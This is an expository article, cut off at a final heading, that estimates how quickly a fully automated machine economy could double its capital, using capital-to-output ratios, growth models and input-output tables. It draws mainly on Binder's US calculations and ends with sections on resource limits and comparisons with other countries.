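# How fast a self-replicating machine economy could double

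## What it means for a machine economy to double

A self-replicating machine economy is a hypothetical economy in which machines do all the work of production, including making more machines. Researchers usually express how fast it could grow as a doubling time, which is the time its physical capital (factories, machines, robots, buildings and infrastructure) would take to double. Published estimates range from days or weeks at the limits of what technology might allow, to about a year with today's production methods, to several years for the first doubling starting from today's economy.

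Most recent work on the question starts from artificial intelligence. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that software able to do every job a person can do remotely could also operate a robot, because remote work already includes real-time control and spatial reasoning. The estimates of how fast the physical machinery could then multiply take such software as given and leave aside whether and when it will exist.

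### Why capital now takes decades to double

Physical capital grows slowly in rich countries. FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for United States*, a Penn World Table series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes, puts the American stock at $79.5 trillion in 2022 and $80.8 trillion in 2023, both in 2021 dollars. At that growth rate of 1.7% a year, the stock doubles in about 42 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that the capital input of private nonfarm businesses grew 2.7% in 2025, which would mean doubling in 26 years. But the bureau also counts software and research as capital, and in 2024 this intellectual property supplied 1.6 of that year's 2.7 percentage points of growth. Four decades is therefore a better estimate of the doubling time for factories and machines.

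Structures are a larger part of what would have to double than machinery is. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026), structures made up $76.0 trillion of the $94.6 trillion in US fixed assets in the third quarter of 2025.

Growth is slow because people consume most output, and most investment only replaces capital that has worn out. Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of its output, people consume four-fifths of that output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year (depreciation). The remaining fifth of output is invested, which adds 6.7% to the capital stock. Replacing worn-out capital takes 5 points of that, leaving 1.7 points for growth. The four-fifths is Binder's figure for consumption today; the other two numbers are illustrative.

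The country could grow much faster for a while by consuming less. China's capital stock more than doubled between 2005 and 2011 with human workers, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*. By 2023 its growth had slowed to about 7% a year, a doubling time of ten years. Several things could have slowed it. One that applies everywhere is that more machines are of little use without more people to run them. Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models of automation, that capital accumulates as output grows but the workforce does not, so labor becomes the scarcer factor and holds output back.

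The size of the effect depends on how well machines can substitute for people. In a standard textbook formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function with a capital share of one-third, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%. Doubling them again raises it by another 26%. Each added machine therefore adds less output than the last, while the same share of a growing stock wears out each year, until investment only replaces what wears out. The formula may even overstate the gain from adding machines, since Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that capital and labour substitute for each other no more easily than it assumes. Rich countries have kept growing because better technology makes each worker about 2% more productive each year.

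### What changes when machines do the work

Under full automation, machines do every task in production, so no human labour is needed. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds artificial labour to a standard growth model and describes it as "labour-like in production, and capital-like in accumulation". Robots do the work of people, but factories can build more robots, so labour becomes a product that can be manufactured like any other.

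Once labour no longer limits production, output can grow in proportion to capital. Twice as many mines, mills, factories and robots produce twice as much of everything, including mines, mills, factories and robots. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, the growth rate depends on a single number, A, which they describe as "how many machines a machine can build per year". Growth can continue without new ideas because a shortage of workers no longer limits the gains from adding machines.

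A machine economy could still run short of something else, such as land or minerals. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of the economy below 5% and see no marked rise. If the other 95% goes to capital that machines can reproduce, then under the same textbook formula, doubling capital raises output by 93% instead of 26%. After ten doublings, a thousandfold expansion, each unit of capital would produce 29% less than at the start. So output is only approximately proportional to capital, but the approximation is fairly good over the first several doublings, provided no single resource proves impossible to replace.

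The word "full" also doesn't have to mean that machines do every job. The speed of replication depends on the work of making capital goods: mining, smelting, machining, assembly, construction, and the transport and power behind them. A machine economy could double quickly even if people still did all the childcare. If machines couldn't do a few industrial tasks, that wouldn't stop growth immediately either. Binder estimates that if humans must still do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers, because the people displaced from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. This assumes that they can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it.

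### Growth rate, doubling time, payback time and replication time

The growth rate g is the continuous proportional growth of the capital stock per year. At a steady g, a stock that starts at K₀ reaches K₀ × e^(gt) after t years, and it has doubled when e^(gt) = 2. The doubling time is therefore 0.693/g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. A growth rate of 1 per year multiplies the stock by 2.72 each year, which is faster than doubling every year.

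Payback time is how long capital takes to produce output equal to what it took to build. Replication time is how long one machine, factory or organism takes to make a complete copy of itself. Writers often treat both as the doubling time, which is sometimes correct.

Suppose a machine with a payback time of one year makes the parts of another such machine. Suppose first that a copy can do nothing until it is complete. One machine becomes two after one year and four after two years, so payback time, replication time and doubling time are all one year.

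Now suppose new capacity starts work as soon as it exists, even if it amounts to only a fraction of a machine. Capacity added in January is then already producing in February. The stock reaches 1.65 machines' worth after six months, compared with 1.5 under simple addition, and passes 2 after 0.69 years. This is compound interest at 100% a year. At that rate, $1 grows to $2 in a year if the bank credits interest once, $2.44 if quarterly, $2.61 if monthly, and $2.72 if continuously. If T is the payback time and all output is immediately reinvested in new capital, the growth rate g is 1/T and the doubling time is 0.693 × T.

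A large economy is closer to the continuous case, since this week's steel can always go into some project. But a half-built factory produces nothing, so the delay between committing materials or energy and having capital in operation, called the lag, lengthens the doubling time. With a six-month lag, the machine with a one-year payback would again take almost exactly a year to double its stock.

Growth is also slower if the economy reinvests only a share s of its output and a share d of its capital wears out each year. The growth rate is then g = s/T − d, which is Trammell and Korinek's equation for the growth of capital, with 1/T in place of their A. For the one-year machine, reinvesting half of output and losing 5% of capital a year gives g = 0.45 and a doubling time of 1.5 years. Replacing worn-out capital takes only a tenth of investment here, compared with three-quarters in the round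 numbers for today's economy.

| Case | Growth rate g (per year) | Doubling time | Stock after one year, from a start of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US capital stock, 2022–23 | 0.017 | 42 years | 1.02 |
| China's capital stock, 2005–11 | 0.12 | 5.6 years | 1.13 |
| One-year payback, half of output reinvested, 5% depreciation | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 1.57 |
| One-year payback, whole copies one at a time | 0.69 (average) | 1 year | 2.00 |
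| One-year payback, all output reinvested continuously | 1.00 | 0.69 years | 2.72 |

The share an economy reinvests depends on its owners as well as its machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* uses "breakaway" only for the point at which savings from the income of capital and artificial labour cover the investment needed for further automation. Before that point, automation can advance a long way and still depend on human workers' savings.

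All these conversions assume that production methods stay the same. If machines become twice as easy to build, T halves and the growth rate doubles, so the doubling time changes as technology improves. Very short doubling times cannot last long, because a stock that doubled every week for a year would grow by a factor of about 4.5 quadrillion.

### What copies itself

Estimates of economic growth mostly concern groups of machines that replicate together, rather than a single device that builds another like it, which the mathematician John von Neumann described in the abstract. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how robots could speed up physical production, the replicating unit is a set of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together, the members of the set can make everything in it, although none can copy itself.

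A robot's payback time is a poor guide to the doubling time of the economy around it. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. It earns back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Yet Binder expects a fully automated economy to take about a year to double. The robot's price covers only the use of existing factories, power plants and mines for as long as it takes to make one robot, but doubling the economy means building all of those a second time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's more technical treatment from 2026, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of output in an economy growing as fast as it can, and construction makes up nearly a fifth.

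The number of robots is a poor measure for the same reason. According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, but the rest of the world's capital did not double in that time. An economy's robots, buildings and output all double together only when it grows in fixed proportions.

A network also has no obvious moment when it finishes a copy, since some part of it is always under construction. Growth rate is therefore a better measure for an economy than replication time, which suits a bacterium or a single self-copying device. As a shortcut, Forethought treats payback time as doubling time, reasoning that if a $1 billion factory produces $1 billion of new capital a year, the stock could double in a year. With continuous reinvestment and no lag, the same factory would imply a doubling time of 0.69 years. This 30% difference comes only from the choice of convention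 and is small beside the other uncertainties.

### Bounds, maximum rates and forecasts

Authors use "doubling time" for three kinds of claim that call for different evidence.

A single constraint can set an upper bound on growth. Suppose a power system takes one year to deliver as much energy as it took to build. Even if all of that energy went into building more power systems, the energy supply could not grow faster than a rate of 1 per year. An economy that runs on these systems therefore cannot sustain a doubling time shorter than 0.69 years, however fast its factories are. It might grow much more slowly, since steel or machine tools might take longer to reproduce than power plants.

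The von Neumann growth rate accounts for all the constraints together. It is the fastest steady growth that a given set of production methods allows when all output goes back into production. Binder calculates it from government tables of what each American industry buys from the others, which gives the doubling time of about a year. An economy growing at this rate would look very different from today's, with far more of its output in machinery, metals and construction and almost nothing for consumers. The rate is a ceiling only if production methods stay the same. Binder calls it a conservative lower bound on growth for readers who expect AI to improve those methods.

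A forecast must also account for how much people will consume, what equipment the economy starts with, how long the changeover takes, and what governments permit. Binder's figures show how much such conditions can change the doubling time. At the maximum rate, the economy doubles in about a year. If it reinvests half its output, doubling takes 20 months. Starting from the present economy, which has few robots and too few of the machine tools for building them, total production would take several years to double for the first time. These figures are consistent with one another, but a headline that quotes one without its conditions can easily mislead.

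Even the estimate of several years assumes that full automation is possible and that people choose to invest in it. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about these calculations. A forum user who reposted the interview commented that Binder's analyses show such an expansion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because tables of what industries buy from one another can show how much steel a new steel mill needs, but not whether anyone will be allowed to build it.

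## Estimates from capital-to-output ratios

The simplest estimate of a doubling time uses the capital-to-output ratio, which is the value of an economy's capital divided by its yearly output, expressed in years. With full automation and full reinvestment, this ratio is the payback time, so multiplying it by 0.693 gives the doubling time.

### The one-sector formula

The method treats the economy as a single sector making a single good, which people can either consume or install as capital. If K is the capital stock and Y a year's output, the payback time T is K/Y. The earlier growth equation, g = s/T − d, where s is the share of output reinvested and d the rate of depreciation, then becomes:

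g = s × (Y/K) − d

The estimate depends on whether output per unit of capital (Y/K) stays constant as the capital stock grows. With a fixed workforce, Y/K falls, so even an economy that reinvested everything would eventually stop growing. If an economy's capital is worth 3.2 years of output and loses 5% a year, roughly the US figures, the stock would at first grow at 26% a year if people consumed nothing. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula with a capital share of one-third, growth would stop when the stock reached about 16 times its original size.

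Under full automation, the ratio of output to capital (Y/K) stays constant because labour becomes part of capital. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, owners divide their capital between equipment and robots that do what workers do. Once the robots far outnumber the people, doubling K doubles both the equipment and the workforce, so output doubles too. Economists call this an AK model, after the equation Y = A × K.

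### American factories

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar apply the method to US manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. The payback time is therefore about 2.1 years, and with continuous reinvestment the doubling time is 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate falls from 0.48 to 0.40 per year and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

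Their note gives both sums in billions and inverts the ratio in its table, so the figures need checking against data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes the bureau's figures, puts the capital of hotels and other accommodation alone at $579 billion in 2022, so manufacturing cannot have had only $5.4 billion. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025), also from the bureau, puts all American fixed assets at $86.4 trillion that year. At $5.4 trillion, manufacturing would hold 6% of the total, which is plausible for a sector that produces about a tenth of the country's output. This check shows that the unit should be trillions, but it does not confirm the exact sum.

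### The whole economy

The same calculation gives slower growth for whole economies. American fixed assets were worth $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024, according to FRED, and Trammell and Korinek put that year's GDP at $29 trillion. *GATE* (2025), a paper on a simulation of AI and economic growth by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses starting values of $450 trillion for world capital and $110 trillion for world output.

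| Capital counted | Capital | Yearly output | Payback time | Doubling time without depreciation | Doubling time with depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturing, 2022 | $5.4 trillion | $2.6 trillion | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.7 years (at 8%) |
| All US fixed assets, 2024 | $91.5 trillion | $29 trillion | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.6 years (at 5%) |
| World, GATE's starting values | $450 trillion | $110 trillion | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 3.9 years (at 6.5%) |

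Structures explain much of the difference. The Federal Reserve counts $73.5 trillion of the American total as structures, which include houses, schools and roads as well as factories. A $400,000 house that rents for $20,000 a year takes 20 years to produce its own value, and a machine economy could expand without building more houses. The remaining $18 trillion, mostly equipment, software and research, equals about seven and a half months of GDP. An economy that needed no new structures could double that part in about five months. A machine economy would need some, so this figure is useful only as an extreme case.

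The world figure is the least reliable of the three. *GATE* infers the $450 trillion from a saving rate of 27% and depreciation of 6%, a method that is exact only for an economy that isn't growing. If the capital stock grows 3% a year, the same rates imply a ratio of 3, close to the American ratio.

### Longer hours, robot workers and better management

Davidson and Hadshar adjust the factory estimate for round-the-clock running, labour costs and better management. The formula shows roughly how much each could matter, though the numbers here are only illustrative.

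Suppose the average plant runs 80 of the week's 168 hours. Running it for all 168 would produce 2.1 times as much with the same equipment. If machines wear out in proportion to use, depreciation rises by the same factor, and the doubling time falls from 1.7 years to about 0.8. The gain would be smaller in steelmaking, chemicals and chipmaking, where many plants already run day and night.

Better management also raises output per unit of capital. A quarter more output from the same plant would cut the doubling time from 1.7 years to 1.3. It is hard to know in advance whether AI managers could achieve an increase that large.

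The $2.6 trillion of output includes the wages of factory workers, which a fully automated economy could reinvest. But the $5.4 trillion of capital doesn't include anything to replace those workers, so the economy would have to build robots as well. Output per dollar of capital could end up higher or lower, depending on the price of the robots.

In a rough calculation using Trammell and Korinek's model with equipment and robots, full automation raises output per dollar of capital if a robot that does one worker's job costs less than about $48,000, including the computers that run it. This assumes a capital share of one-third and $125,000 of capital for each of the world's 3.6 billion workers, a figure implied by *GATE*'s starting values. If the robot cost $30,000, output per dollar would be 37% higher than today, and at $100,000 it would be 39% lower. Using today's ratio for a machine economy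 therefore means assuming a robot price near $48,000.

### What growth models find

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson found a similar speed using a different method. He took a standard growth model and let computers replace human workers once they became cheap enough. World output then grew at 45% a year instead of 4.3%, doubling every 18 months. Hanson ignored depreciation and assumed that new capital could start work instantly, which both speed up growth. But the model also has strongly diminishing returns, which slows growth. Doubling every input, including machine workers, raises output by only 71%.

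The falling price of computers drives growth in this model. Hanson assumed that price would halve every two years, and under full automation the decline applies to the whole workforce. If the price took four years to halve, the same equation would give a doubling time of 2.8 years. If it stopped falling, growth would drop back to about 4.3%. The assumption suits office work better than factory work, because motors, gearboxes and steel have not become cheaper nearly as fast as chips. The agreement between Hanson's 18 months and the 1.7 years from manufacturing is therefore largely a coincidence.

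Hanson's result is also sensitive to how much each input contributes to output. Raising those contributions by a fifth, while slowing general technological progress to keep growth before automation about the same, cuts the doubling time to under six months.

Trammell and Korinek calculate long-run growth when a fixed input, such as land, earns 5% of income, though they do not forecast a doubling time. Growth is then the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05, or 20 times that rate, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is one-third. If technology improved only fast enough to produce today's 2% growth per worker, a fully automated economy would settle at about 27% growth a year and double every 2.6 years. This assumes that technology improves no faster after automation than before it.

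GATE models the approach to full automation. More computing power lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in world output may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30% a year, doubling output in under 2.6 years, when AI can do 50% to 70% of tasks. In a harsher scenario, developers capture less of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Growth is then 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated, but it still passes 30% around full automation.

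The assumption that software can replace all labour without robots makes growth in these results too fast, while holding technology outside AI constant makes it too slow. The announcement of the model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), gives growth of 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year during automation and advises against treating such figures as precise predictions. This caution seems wise, since Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the model's default growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely.

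Unlike the simple ratio, *GATE* includes the extra cost of building quickly. In its formula, adding an amount I of capital in a year costs I + aI²/(2K), where a is one year by default. Applying this formula to the factory figures lengthens the doubling time from 1.7 years to 2.2. The paper cites British estimates that put a between one and three years, and at three years the doubling time would be 2.8 years. Those estimates come from firms run by people and growing at ordinary rates, so it is unclear how far they apply to a machine economy.

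### Problems with today's ratio

Housing inflates the whole-economy ratio, but the ratio for manufacturing alone leaves out the capital of the mines, power stations, ports and construction firms that factories need. Services also distort the whole-economy ratio. According to CEIC, American hotels and other accommodation held $588 billion of capital in 2023, more than the $489 billion held by the entire construction industry. The right ratio covers only the industries that machines need to make more machines, with each industry weighted by how much of its output they need. Those weights can be calculated from input-output tables. Land is less of a problem in the American figures because fixed assets exclude it, although a ratio of national wealth to income would include it.

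Prices also complicate these estimates. The ratio compares capital and output in dollars, but an economy cannot convert a dollar of drug output into a dollar's worth of lathes. Part of the drug's value comes from its patent, and a machine economy would have little use for more of the drug. An economy that put all its output into capital would also bid up the price of machine tools at first.

Over a longer period, investment can go to whatever is scarce, and some prices would move in the method's favour. Wages make up much of the cost of buildings, the largest part of the capital stock, so cheap robot labour could make that stock much cheaper to reproduce. But it would also make factory output cheaper, and the payback time shortens only if the price of capital falls further than the price of what it produces. The ratio alone isn't enough to tell which price would fall further.

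### Tasks that resist automation

If machines cannot do some necessary task, human labour becomes scarce again and diminishing returns come back. How soon this happens depends on the share of tasks left to people and on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

In Trammell and Korinek's version, as machines are added without limit, output approaches a ceiling of u^((1−ρ)/ρ) times what people could produce alone. Here u is the share of tasks that only people can do, and ρ is negative, falling further below zero the harder it is to substitute tasks for one another. Binder's 20-fold expansion, with one task in 20 left to people, is the extreme case in which tasks combine in fixed proportions. With the same share and GATE's default of ρ = −0.65, the ceiling is about 2,000-fold, or 11 doublings. If displaced workers cannot move to the remaining human tasks, it falls to 100-fold.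 If half of all tasks are left to people, it is less than sixfold even if everyone can move. Growth slows well before output reaches any of these ceilings.

The economy could double quickly several times only if few tasks are hard to automate. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), economists writing for the Anthropic Institute, model an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. In that scenario, economic growth reaches 15% a year, which doubles the economy in five years.

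Tasks other than making capital goods need not slow replication, but Trammell and Korinek show that if consumer services still need people, consumption grows more slowly than the capital stock. They also argue that human abilities are finite, so machines that matched all of them could do the new jobs that economies keep inventing for people.

Some models don't predict rapid growth even if AI fully replaces workers. RAND, a research organisation, found that annual GDP growth would be on average 3.8 percentage points higher if AI could completely replace human workers than if it only assisted them. Added to 2% growth, that would double the economy in about 12 years. In the one-sector formula, an economy with America's capital-to-output ratio would grow at that pace if it reinvested about a third of its output, so growth can be slow under full automation if people consume most of what machines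 make.

### Fixed resources

Land and minerals would restore diminishing returns sooner if they accounted for a larger share of output. *GATE* lets users set the contribution of fixed resources anywhere from zero, the default, to 30%. At 30%, and without technological progress, an economy that began with the factory ratio and 8% depreciation would stop growing after between eight and nine doublings, even if it reinvested all its output. At 5%, the upper end of what Trammell and Korinek consider realistic, it could double about 50 times before depreciation offset all new investment.

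Both calculations assume that enough extra machinery can always make up for having less of the resource. If it can't, the resource eventually halts growth, whatever its share of income is today. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near. Rare-earth metals are widespread at low concentrations, so the main constraint is the energy needed to extract them, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. That leaves room for about 12 doublings of energy use, which would take about two decades at 1.7 years each.

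## Estimates from input-output tables

Input-output tables record what every industry in a country buys from every other. They provide the industry weights that the simple capital-to-output ratio lacks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the American tables to estimate that a fully automated economy that reinvested everything could double in nine months to 1.2 years.

### What the tables record

Each column of an input-output table lists one industry's purchases. The column for aircraft manufacturing has an entry for aluminium, and the column for aluminium smelting has entries for ore and electricity. Dividing each entry in the aircraft column by the value of the industry's output gives the dollars of every other product that go into a dollar of aircraft.

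The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, according to Binder, came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the tables to study how quickly industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis takes years to turn their answers into tables, so the latest detailed set describes 2017.

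Recipes also show indirect requirements. Suppose a dollar of machines takes 30 cents of steel and 5 cents of machine parts, and a dollar of steel takes 10 cents of steel and 5 cents of machine parts. The two industries must make $1.07 of machines and $0.36 of steel in total to deliver $1 of machines, because the steel and parts they use also take steel and parts to make.

Let A be the matrix whose entry a_ij is the dollars of product i that industry j uses up per dollar of output. If x lists the industries' outputs and d lists what customers receive, then x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) calls (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. There is exactly one set of outputs x for any demand d, provided every industry sells its product for more than it spends on inputs.

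These recipes cover only what production uses up. Growth also depends on equipment, so a second matrix, K, gives the value of each capital good an industry holds per dollar of its yearly output. A third, D, gives how much of each good the industry needs every year to replace worn-out capital. *Dynamic intersectoral models with power-law memory* (2017) derives Leontief's own model of a growing economy, which includes this replacement in A and treats the recipes as constant.

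### The balanced-growth equation

If people consume nothing, every product has three uses: as an input, as a replacement for worn-out capital, or as new capital. When all industries grow at the same rate g, each adds g times its existing capital in a year. Output and uses then balance when:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries can satisfy this equation. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes the original problem as finding the largest growth factor per period at which the output of every good is at least that factor times the amount used in production. John von Neumann also let the economy choose among several methods for making each good, but government tables give one average recipe per industry, which reduces the problem to ordinary matrix algebra.

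Rearranging the equation gives:

(1/g)x = (I − A − D)⁻¹Kx

The matrix on the right converts a list of outputs into the total production, direct and indirect, needed to build the capital that produces them. For a balanced mix, the matrix multiplies every output by the same number, called an eigenvalue. This number is 1/g, the payback time in years for the whole set of industries.

A matrix can have many eigenvalues, but all except the largest would require some industry to produce a negative amount. The largest corresponds to positive output from every industry, by the Perron–Frobenius theorem for matrices without negative entries, as long as every industry depends directly or indirectly on every other. The largest eigenvalue is therefore the payback time, and its reciprocal is the maximum growth rate.

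Prices explain why no other mix of industries would let the whole economy grow faster. The same matrices imply one set of prices at which every industry earns the same return on its capital, and that return equals g. At those prices, the capital an economy adds in a year is worth g times the capital it already has, whatever its mix of industries, so some goods can grow faster than g only if others grow more slowly. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out von Neumann's general version of this link between growth and interest.

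The balanced mix matters even for an economy that starts far from it. Turnpike theorems in economics show that the best long-run plan is to move to this mix and stay close to it for most of the time.

### An example with steel and machines

The two industries above can serve as a complete economy once they have some capital. The numbers are illustrative, including the 10% of all capital that wears out each year.

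| Per $1 of yearly output | Steel industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Machine parts used up | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Steel structures in place | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Machines in place | $1.00 | $0.50 |

Write S for steel output and M for machine output. After subtracting inputs and replacements, what remains of each product must equal g times the stock of it already in place:

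0.85S − 0.35M = g(0.50S + 0.50M)

0.90M − 0.15S = g(1.00S + 0.50M)

Eliminating S and M leaves 0.25g² + 1.3g − 0.7125 = 0, whose solutions are g = 0.50 and g = −5.7. The second requires one industry to have negative output. The first gives equal outputs of steel and machines and a growth rate of 0.50 a year, so this economy doubles in 1.4 years.

Suppose each industry produces $100. Inputs use $40 of the steel and replacements use $10, leaving $50 to add to the $100 stock of steel structures. Inputs use $10 of the machines and replacements use $15, leaving $75 to add to the $150 stock of machines. Both stocks therefore grow at a rate of 0.50, which confirms the result.

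If steel output is $60 and machine output is $40, steel structures could grow at 0.74. But the economy makes only $27 of new machines to add to a stock of $80, so machines grow at 0.34 and limit the growth of everything that needs them. If the outputs are reversed, steel becomes the scarce product and grows at 0.26.

Adding restaurants to this economy would not change how fast it could double. Restaurants buy steel and machines, but making steel and machines doesn't require meals, so the fastest-growing mix contains no restaurants. The calculation excludes consumer industries in this way, so nobody has to choose which ones to leave out.

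### Binder's calculation for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, as revised by Binder in May 2026, solves the same equation for 398 sectors instead of two. A comes from the 2017 input-output tables. For K, Binder took the value of equipment and structures in about 70 broader industries, split it into about 60 types of asset, and matched each type to the sector that makes it. D uses separate depreciation rates for equipment (typically 10–20% a year) and structures (typically 2–4%).

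Private industry also relies on public capital, so Binder added $4.9 trillion of highways, $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems and $0.7 trillion of public power utilities, and assigned them to the industries that use them. The total came to about $34 trillion.

The calculation covers four levels of utilisation, based mainly on a Census Bureau survey of factories:

- Current: plants run as they do now.
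- Full production: plants keep their existing shifts but leave no machine idle during them.
- Emergency: plants run around the clock, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.
- Continuous: every plant runs all 168 hours of the week without stopping, which is a theoretical maximum.

If a plant doubles its output from the same equipment, for example by also running at night, its entries in K halve but its entries in A stay the same, because a ton of steel still takes the same amount of ore.

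In the simplest version, labour is free. To include its cost, Binder adds robots and computing as two more sectors. Industries own robots as capital, and need 10 cents' worth for every dollar a year they now spend on physical labour. This figure assumes a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees. Replacing any worker, whether or not the job is physical, also takes computing, which industries rent from data centres. This requires about 5 cents of data-centre capital per dollar of yearly wages.

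For robots, one of the new sectors, Binder combines the recipes for machinery (40%), electronics (30%), motor vehicles (20%) and electrical equipment (10%), and assumes that robot factories need as much capital as car factories.

The table shows how the growth rate falls as Binder adds each cost. Every figure assumes that the economy reinvests all its output.

| Growth rate (per year) | Current | Full production | Emergency | Continuous |
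|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time after all steps | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

The last step assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder's sequel, gives each sector its own lag and reaches a similar growth rate. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the emergency and continuous cases, because robots could service machines faster than people do but could not eliminate downtime.

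Running machines continuously instead of at current utilisation more than doubles the growth rate at every step, while all the costs together lower it by about 30%.

Robots and computing have a small effect on the growth rate only if they are cheap. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the growth rate at emergency utilisation would be 0.46 per year before mining costs and delays, a doubling time of 1.5 years. The economy would double in 2.1 years at current utilisation and in one year if it ran continuously. In these results, the tenfold cost increase removes about two-fifths of the growth rate at emergency utilisation, more than costlier mining and delays remove together, though Binder has since described its effect as insignificant.

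### What the fastest-growing economy makes

Six sectors that now produce about a tenth of American output would produce over three-fifths of it in the fastest-growing mix.

| Sector | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
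| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Machinery's share grows most, to 16 times its present level. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output, less than robot manufacturing. The exact shares are unreliable because they use today's prices, which would change greatly in such an economy.

An older calculation found a similarly large gap between the actual economy and the fastest-growing one. Ochoa (1989), in *Values, prices, and wage-profit curves in the US economy*, solved essentially the same equation for 71 American industries between 1947 and 1972. He was studying theories of value, where the solution is the highest possible rate of profit, which assumes zero wages. In 1967, industries' shares in the balanced mix differed from their actual shares by an average of 386%.

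### Poorer ores and scarcer fuel

A growing economy uses up its best ore deposits first. Binder represents this by raising the capital that mining needs per dollar of output. If the metal content of ore halves, a mine must process twice as much rock to produce the same amount of metal, so it needs roughly twice as much capital.

Copper is probably the most important metal constraint. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would mean mining about that much again. The ore at the margin would then contain about 0.37% copper. In an economy ten times today's size it would contain 0.15%, and mining a tonne of copper would take 3.3 times as much capital.

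In rock with less than roughly 0.1% copper, the copper no longer forms separate mineral grains. Extracting it means chemically destroying the surrounding rock, which Binder estimates would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses before that point. Iron matters more to a machine economy, and mining it at ten times today's scale would take at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne.

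Higher metal costs have little effect on growth because mining is a small part of the economy. Realistic cost increases for all metals lower the growth rate at emergency utilisation by only about 0.02.

Fuel is a larger problem. About 1.5 trillion barrels of recoverable oil remain, and Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would use 0.7 to 1 trillion of them, so oil would run short during the second doubling. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If oil and gas took five times as much capital to extract, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58.

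The main results are based on a milder assumption, that all mining needs twice as much capital, which lowers the rate to 0.70. Binder uses this to represent poorer ores and the switch to more expensive electricity. It looks too mild for an economy that has stopped using fossil fuels, since Binder's separate calculations for nuclear power and for solar power with batteries give only 0.45 to 0.50, even at projected 2030 costs and before any delays. The final figure of 0.59 therefore fits the first doubling or two better than later ones.

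### Other countries

To check whether American industry is unusual, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 16 of them, growth rates at current utilisation ranged from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France and averaged 0.54, a doubling time of 1.3 years. These figures exclude Ireland and the United Kingdom as outliers. Ireland's rate of 1.14 reflects multinational companies that book profits there without holding much physical capital in the country, and Binder attributes the United Kingdom's 0.92 to faulty capital data.

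The United States also comes out at 0.54 in this comparison, against 0.61 in the detailed calculation. Most of the difference comes from using 45 sectors instead of 398, which averages industries that need little capital with others that need a lot.

The comparison shows that the American result is typical of rich countries. It can't reveal errors in the method, because every country's figure uses the same equation and similar kinds of data. It also omits China, the world's largest manufacturer. Binder's sequel suggests that developing countries could have higher growth rates because they use more labour and less capital, but Binder could not find tables detailed enough to test this.

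### Dollars in place of tons

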